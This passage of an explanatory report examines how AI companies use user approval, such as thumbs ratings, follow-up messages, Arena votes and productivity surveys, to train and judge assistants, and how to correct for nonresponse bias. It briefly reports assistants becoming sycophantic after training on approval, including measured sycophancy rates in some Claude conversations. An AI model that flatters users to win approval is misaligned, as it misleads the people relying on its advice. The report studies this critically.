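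OpenAI remained interested in training on user approval after the GPT-4o episode. In a December 2025 memo, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the increase in use. Two months earlier, the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

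Meta's 2026 account describes a more cautious method, although its stated goal was engagement. Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward because the user data were still noisy after extensive filtering. They tried five user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments, and whether the person sent another message within ten minutes. They ended up using only thumbs-up and continued conversations, and only to help select example answers for the model to learn from. They say that using such signals directly as rewards is an open research question.

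Comparing several measures can reveal when training has gone too far. Meta's reward model scored the characters' twelfth version above the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, higher than the usual 50% to 65%. In comparisons based on internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. In a test with real users, those who used the new version engaged with it 2.9% less. The new version also used far more emojis than earlier ones. Meta has since treated a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two rates, as a warning.

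This check works only if the signals have different flaws. Annotators and users may both prefer flattery, as participants did in the sycophancy experiments, and the preference model Anthropic tested gave little protection against harmful answers. A company can instead look for flattery directly, without relying on users to notice it or object to it. In a 2026 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

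## User approval as a measure of deployed AI

Companies also use approval to judge how well an assistant is already serving people. They count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, study what users write after a response, cite votes on public websites and ask people how much time they save. These measures rest on different assumptions and do not all err in the same direction. Ratings can make a decent chatbot look terrible, while people may believe that AI saves them time when it actually slows them down.

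### Thumbs ratings

A thumbs-up rate shows how many people benefit only if all four premises hold. The first is that the people who report resemble the current users, which is doubtful because so few report. According to *From Metrics to Meaning* by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, users rated fewer than 5% of the answers from one of Amazon's chatbots. Morandi and Viswanathan give a range of 0.5% to 5% for deployed AI products.

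The response rate also depends on what a company counts. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of a public chatbot's users gave at least one rating. But only 19% of conversations contained a rating, and users rated about 5% of the chatbot's messages.

| Product | Share of answers rated | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's chatbot, February 2025 | 4.1% | 17% |
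| Amazon's chatbot, March 2025 | 3.2% | 15% |
| Public chatbot described in 2023 | 4.8% | 54% |

In March, Amazon's chatbot received 31 thumbs-up and 181 thumbs-down. The chatbot may have been poor, or annoyed users may have been much more likely to press a button. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate it, about 15% of users were satisfied. If 70% were satisfied, then by the odds formula dissatisfied users were about 14 times as likely to rate an answer.

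Morandi and Viswanathan believe that dissatisfied users usually give feedback more often than satisfied ones. This would fit the deployment they cite, where quality was estimated at 34% from feedback and 83% after a correction. If reporting depended only on satisfaction, dissatisfied users there would have been about nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. However, the 83% is an estimate from their own earlier publication, and nobody has checked it against the opinions of the users who didn't respond. The core method of that publication also badly underestimated quality in their later simulation. That simulation can't show which users respond more in practice, because they programmed its dissatisfied users to respond more often.

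The evidence therefore suggests that thumbs ratings often understate satisfaction, but it doesn't show by how much. It also doesn't apply to every feedback button. The hearts on Meta's chatbot record only approval, and the chatbot described in 2023 received slightly more thumbs-up than thumbs-down.

Ratings do contain information about quality. Paid raters who judged messages from the 2023 chatbot were more likely to call a message "good" if users had liked it, and much less likely if users had disliked it. For about 86% of the thumbs-down, the reason users gave was that the answer made no sense or was off topic. People can see those faults at once, but a fluent answer with the wrong tax rule looks fine.

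Zhao and colleagues tried to estimate what users who left no rating thought after Amazon updated its chatbot. An AI judge scored answers on qualities such as whether they stuck to their sources and covered the whole question. The researchers measured how these scores related to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used that relationship to predict satisfaction with all the answers, including the unrated ones. The 134 ratings alone suggested that the update had raised satisfaction, but the predictions for 3,302 questions suggested that it had lowered it.

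The thumbs and the predictions are both weak evidence, so this comparison does not show that the thumbs were misleading and the predictions were right. The researchers compared one month with the next instead of assigning users to versions at random. The apparent gain came from a subsample of questions, with an adjustment for the kind of user, while the positive share of all ratings fell slightly. The predictions assume that an answer's scores relate to its user's satisfaction in the same way whether or not the user clicks, and nobody can check that with the clicks alone.

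### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

Companies can estimate satisfaction among users who never press a rating button by looking for complaints in their replies, such as "no, I asked for a vegetarian recipe."

A user's next message often reveals whether the chatbot's last answer satisfied them. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), researchers trained a classifier to detect this satisfaction. On a research dataset, its accuracy was about 75% when it saw only the conversation up to the answer and about 95% when it also saw the user's reply. The gain was smaller on conversations from a deployed chatbot, where a combined score for accuracy rose from 65 to 71 out of 100. The deployed chatbot's users did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad answer, and many people don't do so in ordinary use.

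*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied automated classifiers to a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT* summarizes the results on satisfaction. The classifier labeled about three interactions good for each bad one in late 2024, and more than four by July 2025. Excluding interactions with neither label, the share labeled good rose from about 75% to more than 80%.

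These figures look far better than the 34% from Morandi and Viswanathan's deployment, but they come from different products and cover different groups of users. Thumbs ratings leave out everyone who does not click, and inference from the next message leaves out everyone who does not write one, whether they got a perfect answer and closed the window or gave up.

The odds formula still applies, with the rates at which users write a revealing reply replacing the rates at which they click. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, and 30% of the satisfied users show it in a reply. If 60% of the dissatisfied users write back to correct the assistant, the classifier will find 210 good interactions and 180 bad ones, or 54% good. If dissatisfied users mostly leave and only 10% write back, it will find 210 good and 30 bad, or 88% good. The method collects many more opinions than a rating button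 does, but the first premise still holds.

Approval also varies by subject. Solveo gives ratios of good to bad of more than 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, which includes making images. ChatGPT may be better at conversation than at images, but we would also expect this order if users judged answers by the faults they could see. Users can see immediately that a picture has the wrong number of people in it, and code often fails when someone runs it, but someone who confides in ChatGPT about a friendship gets no such clear sign that the reply is wrong.

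In the study that National Review quotes, Chatterji and colleagues found that messages asking for information or advice received higher quality ratings than other messages, both from the classifier and from users directly. This fits the same explanation. The two measures are missing different people, so their agreement makes it less likely that selection alone produced the difference. It does not show that the advice was good, because both measures record opinions that users formed before acting on it.

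The labels are also uncertain. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, points out that the researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 conversations. When people judged the quality of the interactions, their agreement had a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree 60% of the time by chance, for example, this means they agreed about 65% of the time. The study also excluded business accounts, so its results may not apply to people whose employer chose their assistant.

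### Votes on public websites

Because Arena hides the models' names, its rankings do not depend on the third premise, that choosing a product leaves its rating unchanged. But a vote records only which answer someone preferred, so one answer can win even if both answers give bad advice.

A company that uses the rankings as evidence about its own users has to assume that Arena's voters want similar things and ask similar questions. Anyone can enter a prompt, but many visitors presumably come to compare AI models, which is an unusual reason to ask a question. A hospital that wants an assistant for its nurses would learn more from testing it with 50 nurses than from a million Arena votes on riddles and website designs.

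Voters also respond to presentation. In 2024, the site's researchers found that longer answers and answers with more headings, lists and other formatting tended to win more votes, even after controlling for the model. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a list can be easier to read. The site began offering rankings that adjust for style, but no adjustment can show whether a particular voter liked the extra detail or just the look of it.

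The published scores can themselves suffer from survivorship bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, chance typically moves each score 10 points up or down, and the company picks the variant with the highest score, that score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen variant would remove this excess if the ranking excluded the votes used to choose it.

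### Time saved in a randomized trial

People who report how much time AI saves them must compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI, but they observe only the first. A randomized trial can estimate the second. In one such trial, experienced programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took and usually recorded their screens.

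| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought on average that it took 80 minutes with AI, but the trial indicated that it took 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% interval: 2% to 39%), but even at the low end, the developers had overestimated the benefit by more than 20 percentage points.

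Selective reporting and attrition don't explain this error, because the researchers surveyed all the developers after the study. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times.

The screen recordings suggest that the developers lost time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, although they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it also felt faster. Many kept using the AI code editor from the trial, so anyone judging it by retention would have called it a success, even though it apparently slowed the developers down. That judgment might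 still have been right if they valued the reduced effort more than the lost time.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on large projects they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other kinds of software or to later models. The more lasting finding is that people can use a tool for dozens of hours without learning whether it saves them time.

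### When enthusiasts are missing

METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that ran the trial, started a larger one in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that by then some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

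The people and tasks missing from this experiment were therefore those for which AI seemed most useful, which is the opposite of what happens when a company surveys its remaining customers. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks that benefit, the researchers will measure a saving of about 7% on the remaining 70. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the tasks were withheld beforehand.

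Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the time saved and calls them very weak evidence about the size of the benefit. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

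Correcting for the missing tasks is difficult because developers withheld them expecting AI to help a great deal, and the first trial had shown that such expectations can be wrong. But the gap between two hours and 20 hours is much harder to misjudge than a difference of a few minutes. METR also believed, based on conversations with participants, that AI was speeding up developers more than it had a year earlier.

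The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also harder to submit than well-defined ones, although AI might have helped more with them. This could have made AI seem less helpful in the trial than it was across all the developers' work. It does not explain why they misjudged its effect on the tasks they did submit.

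### Surveys of time saved

Surveys reach more people than trials, but respondents can misjudge AI's effects, and it is uncertain who chooses to answer. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate of the change in their work's value was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

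AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because they use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on her main project and 10 hours using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 120 hours instead of 40, so she is three times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much to her as 20 hours on the main project, her week is worth 50 hours on that project, or 1.25 times as much as a 40-hour week without AI.

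Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. At a 2% response rate, without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the true share who would answer yes to a yes-or-no question could lie anywhere in a range 98 percentage points wide. METR paid about 70% of the respondents an average of $200, which may have brought in some people with no strong opinion about AI. Half of respondents regularly used the coding tool Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains.

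METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect. Their work may also be harder to speed up. METR leans weakly toward the view that they were more realistic. It also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

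Some survey results leave out people whom AI disappointed. Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of those who used AI daily said they were more productive than their peers. That figure does not count someone who tried AI for a month, found it a waste of time and stopped. Productive people may also be more likely to take up new tools, so the 92% could be more productive than their peers for reasons other than AI.

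An average can also be misleading if heavy users are more likely to answer the survey. Suppose half of the scientists who answer use AI every day and save 12 hours a week, while the other half save two. The survey average will be seven hours. If only a quarter of all scientists use AI daily, the average for the profession is 4.5 hours. The survey average therefore applies to scientists in general only if those who answered use AI about as much as those who did not.

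The scientists' estimates could also be wrong in the way the developers' were. And saving time on one task does not necessarily speed up the whole project. If AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster than they can test them, the untested ones will pile up.

### Where approval works well

User approval is more reliable for questions that do not depend on the weaker premises. For example, a company can use its thumbs-up rate to tell whether satisfaction is rising or falling without knowing its true level, as long as people's reporting habits stay the same.

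When a product's users or their response rate change, the relative rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings may have changed too. Between February and March, the number of questions to Amazon's chatbot rose from 1,413 to 6,616, the response rate fell, and the odds of a positive rating fell by 18%. The odds would have fallen by the same amount with no change in satisfaction if satisfied users' reporting rate had fallen by 18% relative to that of dissatisfied users. Chance could also explain the fall, since the February figure included only ten thumbs-up.

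A steady response rate is reassuring but not conclusive. In the earlier example, satisfied users were four times as likely as dissatisfied ones to leave a rating, and the response rate was 3.1%. If both groups began responding at 3.1%, the overall rate would be unchanged, but the positive share would fall from 90% to 70%. Approval can also rise because dissatisfied users are leaving.

Randomly assigning users to two versions avoids most of these problems. Each version gets a similar mix of loyal customers, habitual complainers and people who never press a rating button. The comparison fails if one version changes who responds, as Meta's chatbot may have done by saying goodbye early. It also fails if people can't yet see the difference that matters, as with the immediate ratings in the simulated store.

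User approval is most useful on matters of taste. If someone asks for a funnier limerick or a warmer color for a logo, whether they like the result is most of what an evaluator needs to know, and no expert can overrule them.

People are authorities only on their own taste. If 60% of users enjoy jokes in their answers and 40% find them tiresome, a company that includes jokes for everyone will annoy the 40%. If those users leave, later ratings will make the jokes look more popular than they were among the original users. Many requests also involve someone else's taste. A groom can judge whether a wedding speech sounds like him, but his approval is weak evidence that the guests will laugh.

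## Ways to recover the missing reports

A company has to find out about the people missing from its ratings to learn how many users its assistant satisfies, and not just whether that number is rising. Each remedy addresses only one distortion and depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Following up a random sample of silent users | Selective reporting | Nearly everyone in the sample answers |
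| Weighting the existing ratings | Selective reporting | Response depends only on things the company has recorded |
| Selection model with randomized prompts | Selective reporting | Prompts change who answers but not what they say |
| Surveying a random sample of people who left | Attrition | The company can reach them and they reply |
| Asking again after some weeks | Approval given too early | Users have seen the consequences and recognized them |
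| Assigning products at random | Post-purchase rationalization | People accept the product they are given |
| Measuring outcomes directly | Mistaken opinions | The company knows what counts as success |

### Following up the silent

In the running example, an assistant satisfies its users in 70% of 10,000 conversations, but 90% of its 310 ratings are positive. The company could pick 200 of the 9,690 unrated conversations at random and try to get an answer from each user, first by email and then by telephone.

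Of the unrated conversations, 6,720 satisfied the user, or 69%, so about 139 of the 200 people should say they were satisfied. The company then combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

estimate = 0.031 × 90% + 0.969 × 69% ≈ 70%

The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The estimate depends almost entirely on the 200 follow-up answers. If the company threw away its 310 ratings and used only the follow-up, it would still get 69%.

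The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz described this method in a 1946 paper. Mailed questionnaires were cheap, but many people ignored them. Interviewers usually got an answer but were expensive, so Hansen and Hurwitz proposed mailing everyone and interviewing a random fraction of those who did not reply. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, trace today's use of the technique to that paper. According to the research organization NORC, the US Census Bureau applied it in the American Community Survey by mailing questionnaires in the first month, telephoning in the second, and then pursuing only a sample of the households that had still not answered.

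The method is less accurate if some of the 200 also refuse to answer. Suppose 80% of the satisfied users in the sample answer but only 50% of the dissatisfied ones. The company hears from about 111 satisfied and 31 dissatisfied people, and its estimate rises to 79%. That is still much more accurate than 90%, because satisfied users are now only 1.6 times as likely to answer, not four times. If the company assumes nothing about the 58 who refused, the worst-case bounds are 57% and 85%, before allowing for chance, compared with 3% and 99.7% from the ratings alone.

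Survey statisticians use the term "hard core" for people who never answer, and Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, proposed estimators for surveys that include them. But any estimate of these people's opinions depends on an assumption about them. It may be better to follow up 100 people with twice the effort per person than to follow up 200. The margin of error would widen from 6 points to 9, but a company can calculate that error, while it can only guess at the bias from refusals.

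### Weighting the ratings a company already has

Follow-up takes time and money, so analysts often try to correct the existing ratings instead. The usual method is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to ratings from the kinds of users who were unlikely to leave one.

Another hypothetical assistant has 5,000 conversations about code and 5,000 about personal matters. Users are satisfied with 50% of the coding conversations and 90% of the personal ones, or 70% overall. They rate 1% of the coding conversations and 5% of the personal ones, so the company gets 25 thumbs-up out of 50 ratings for code and 225 out of 250 for personal matters. The raw average is 83%. Each coding rating stands for 100 conversations and each personal one for 20, so the weighted average is (25 × 100 + 225 × 20)/10,000, or 70%.

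This works because, within each subject, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. In the running example they are not, so the correct weights would be 25 for a thumbs-up and 100 for a thumbs-down. The company can't calculate these weights because it can't observe the two reporting rates. It knows only that 3.1% of conversations have a rating, so it gives every rating the same weight of about 32, and the average stays at 90%.

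*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compared weighted survey answers with official records. The survey asked a random sample of adults about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics agency, which drew the sample, had employment and earnings records for everyone in it, including those who never replied. Among people offered the largest reward for answering, the survey overestimated the share who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points, when the true share was 9.1%. Weighting the answers by age, gender, education and immigration status increased the error to 4.6 points. More elaborate methods, including machine learning, also left substantial bias.

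Designers of recommender systems, which predict what films or songs people will like, have worked on the same problem because people mostly rate what they have chosen. Morandi and Viswanathan drew on this work, which includes inverse weighting and models of taste adapted to biased ratings. A music service can also ask some listeners to rate songs it picked at random, then compare those ratings with the ones people volunteer. An AI company can't ask someone whether a random answer to a stranger's question was useful to them, so its nearest equivalent is the follow-up sample.

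### Selection models and randomized prompts

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a correction that can work even when people's answers affect whether they respond. It requires a factor that changes how likely people are to respond but not what they would say. If approval falls when this factor raises the response rate, the people who were reluctant to respond are probably less satisfied, and the size of the fall helps estimate how much less.

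An AI company can create such a difference by showing a request for a rating after a randomly chosen half of its conversations. Because chance decides who sees the request, the two halves should be equally satisfied. Suppose each half has 10,000 conversations, and the request adds ten percentage points to both reporting rates:

| | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a request | 310 | 280 | 90% |
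| With a request | 1,310 | 980 | 75% |
| Difference | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The bottom row describes the users who respond only when asked. Dividing the extra thumbs-up by the extra ratings shows that 70% of these users were satisfied. This assumes that the request doesn't stop anyone from responding or annoy anyone into giving a lower rating.

The company still doesn't know how satisfied the 8,690 users who ignored the request are. It has to extrapolate from the eager and slightly reluctant users to these very reluctant ones, and the result depends heavily on the assumption it makes. If the very reluctant are like those who needed one request, overall satisfaction is 71%. Heckman's original model assumes that reluctance and satisfaction follow a joint bell curve, which puts the figure at about 27%. If satisfaction falls in a straight line as reluctance rises, the figure is minus 60%, which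 is impossible. All three assumptions fit the table exactly. The first comes closest to the true 70%, but only because of how this example is built.

Persuading more people to respond leaves fewer missing reports to estimate, but this is hard when few people respond in the first place. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) randomized payments and reminders to use Heckman's method. The response rate rose from 1.9% with neither to about 4.5% with payments and two reminders, so more than 95% of those invited still did not respond.

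*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) uses repeated requests instead. Each reminder brings in a more reluctant group, and a record of who answered after which reminder shows how the groups differ. Among undergraduates who answered a survey in Wisconsin, men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to intend an entrepreneurial career, and correcting for nonresponse reduced the gap to 18. On artificial data built to resemble the Norwegian survey, the method's 95% intervals contained the true average for five of six questions, while the uncorrected averages were significantly wrong on all six.

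The correction fails if people's answers change over time, and opinions of advice often do. A woman who got advice on a message to her brother may ignore the first request for feedback and answer the third, after he has replied. If later answers are less favorable, the company can't tell whether reluctant users were less satisfied all along or whether everyone's opinion has fallen.

The Norwegian survey also shows that a higher response rate can make the respondents less representative. The statistics agency offered randomly chosen groups different chances of winning a card worth about $110. The largest rewards raised the response rate from 46% to 52%. Before the lockdown, respondents offered no reward had earned 18% more than the population, and those offered the largest rewards had earned 30% more.

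Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation but declined because the reward was too small from people who never saw it. The two groups differed from the respondents in opposite directions, so rewards and reminders changed the sample in opposite ways. Standard selection models place everyone on one scale from eager to reluctant, and in this survey they gave either very wide ranges or answers far from the truth. Dutz and colleagues came closer with a model that treated the two groups separately. Users of an AI product probably differ in the same way, since some close a request for a rating and others never notice the button.

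### Knowledge of how people use the buttons

A company that can't randomize its requests needs some other outside information, such as the other trader's comment on eBay. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using what the company knows about how people use rating buttons.

They tested the idea with the simulation described earlier, using graded answers on 18 topics from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Their preferred model starts from the loose assumptions that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users rate about 2.5 times as many. It assumes almost nothing about the quality of the answers.

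Without such assumptions, many combinations of quality and response rates fit the same ratings, as in the running example. Dividing the answers into more topics does not help, because each topic adds three unknowns but only two counts.

The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true share of good answers, in percentage points, as dissatisfied users became more likely to respond.

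| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Model with knowledge of the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 36 | 25 | 8 |
| 30 | 43 | 31 | 13 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results begin at 2.5, so the 25 looks like a misprint. At a ratio of 10, four models without the information about buttons were off by 22 to 33 points. Three of their estimates were too low, and the fourth, 85%, was too high.

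The preferred model did well because it assumed the right direction for the effect of satisfaction on response. When satisfaction had no effect on response, the model did worse than the raw average. In the running example, satisfied users respond more, so the same assumption would increase the error. Multiplying the reported odds of 9.33 by 2.5 gives 23.3, so the company would adjust its estimate from 90% to 96% when the truth is 70%.

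Morandi and Viswanathan say a company can get the ratio from its own dashboard. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, they would start from a ratio of 2. That is correct only if half the users are satisfied. The ratio would be about 0.9 if 30% were satisfied and 4.7 if 70% were, so the company has to guess roughly how many users are satisfied, which is what it is trying to find out. They reply that the model allows for a wide range of ratios. But the range within one standard deviation of their starting value runs from about 1.4 to 4.6, which excludes both 0.9 and 4.7.

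In 50 repeated simulations, the model's 95% interval always contained the true share, whereas the interval from a model that assumed equal response rates within each topic never did. However, the first model's interval was typically 40 points wide, even though users had rated about one answer in six. A follow-up sample of 200 people, if they all answered, would give an interval about 12 points wide. The researchers recommend checking the model against a small set of conversations that people have judged, when a company has one.

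### People who left, and opinions that change

None of these corrections reaches people who have stopped using the product. Asking for a reason when someone cancels would reach Ana, who went back to her accountant, but not someone who just stopped opening the app. It is safer to contact a random sample of everyone who signed up, whether or not they stayed, as the Norwegian hospital did when it telephoned its missing back patients.

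Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 people who tried the assistant still use it, and surveys find that 80% of 200 current users and 45% of 200 former users are satisfied. Weighting these results by group size gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 45% = 59%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Former users have less reason to reply than current ones, so refusals are likely to be the main problem. Asking former users why they left would also separate those who no longer needed the assistant from those who were disappointed with it.

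Surveys sent weeks later address a different weakness, seen in the simulated store when ratings fell after shoppers learned what they had bought. To measure such a fall, a company could randomly assign users to be surveyed either the same day or a month later. If it instead surveyed everyone on the first day and compared those answers with the ones it received a month later, it would confuse a change of opinion with a change in who was answering. A later survey would still miss Carla's problem, because she will still not know about her missed deduction.

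A company could randomly assign new customers one of two assistants, without mentioning the other, to remove the effect of customers choosing the product themselves. People with strong preferences may refuse to join an experiment that tells them about both assistants, as some developers did in METR's second trial.

### Outcomes measured apart from opinion

A company can check the results of some tasks without asking for anyone's opinion. A program can run code the AI wrote, and an airline's database shows whether a passenger's flight was changed.

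In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared such checks with people's impressions. AI agents handled simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline, and software did most of the checking by inspecting the database afterward. Three people then read 150 of the conversations and rated how satisfied the customer would be. They gave high ratings to 40, but the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate for all 150 was 57.3%, so a high rating didn't help predict whether the customer had got what they asked for. The researchers also tested deliberately weakened versions of the agents. One had limits that cut it off halfway through, and it received the highest rating of the weakened versions despite achieving nothing.

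These raters read about someone else's problem, and the customers were simulated. A real passenger would find out at the airport that the booking had not changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people judge a transcript, but weaker evidence of what customers say later.

Measured outcomes also miss things. A database can show that a refund went through but not that the customer felt insulted while getting it. Many conversations, including most of those about relationships, have no outcome that anyone could look up. Where a measure does exist, it may cover only part of the benefit. For example, the time a task took doesn't show how tiring it was.

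### AI judges of satisfaction

An AI judge can read all 10,000 conversations and predict whether each user was satisfied, including those who left no report. Its predictions can still inherit the survivorship bias in two ways.

The first comes from its training. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* describes tailoring an AI judge with labeled examples. If the labels come from users who pressed a button, the judge learns those users' opinions. In the running example, its odds of satisfaction would be four times too high for every kind of conversation. If it could not distinguish the conversations, it would predict 90% satisfaction among the silent users too.

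The second comes from what the judge can see. In the customer service experiment, an AI judge that imagined being the customer and saw only the conversation was no better than chance at telling successes from failures. Another judge also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions. Of the conversations this judge approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. It ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as the database checks did. But a company choosing between two good versions is usually comparing agents that are close in quality, and for such pairs the judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time.

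AI judges also struggle to tell what particular people want. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four AI judges could predict which parts of a personalized research report its reader had disliked. They did no better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right two-thirds of the time because there were two liked items for every disliked one. Türkmen and Keleş (2026) had more success in *Whom to Trust?*, where AI judges rating 150,000 conversations from the shopping company Trendyol broadly followed the trends in users' satisfaction but often missed the nuances of dissatisfaction.

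A small random sample of real answers can correct a judge's mistakes. The method, called prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between users and judge to the judge's overall score:

estimate = judge's average for all conversations + (users' average − judge's average) in the sample

If the judge estimates satisfaction at 80% overall and also at 80% in a random sample of 200, but 70% of the users in that sample report being satisfied, the corrected estimate is 80 + (70 − 80) = 70%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) states that the result is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. A more accurate judge makes it more precise. If this judge were wrong about one conversation in ten, always by counting a dissatisfied user as satisfied, the margin of error would shrink from 6 points with the users' answers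 alone to 4. But the method needs answers from a random sample of users, so refusals bias it just as they bias an ordinary follow-up.

### Cost and privacy

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers. If each follow-up cost $20, a margin of 6 points would cost $4,000 and a margin of 3 points would cost $16,000. Large AI companies can easily afford either, but they also have to consider how much they interrupt people. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) point out in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* that evaluations with active users can make the product worse to use. Following up persistently with a few hundred people once a quarter would bother far fewer users than showing a pop-up after every conversation.

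Privacy is harder to deal with, because the users with the most to hide may also have had the most unusual experiences. Someone who asked an assistant about a miscarriage or a debt may not want a stranger to call about it. Payment does not necessarily solve this. *Take it or Leave it* (2012) notes that a reward attracts people who value it more than the privacy and time they give up, which can skew the sample again. It also cites a proof by Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth about surveys in which the harm from lost privacy can depend on the answer in any way. For such surveys, no payment scheme in a broad class can guarantee useful accuracy while leaving every participant at least as well off as if they had refused.

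Companies can still make answering less intrusive. They can ask people at sign-up, before they have any conversation to keep private, for permission to survey them later. They can also show users their own conversation and ask a single question about how things turned out, so no employee has to read the conversation.
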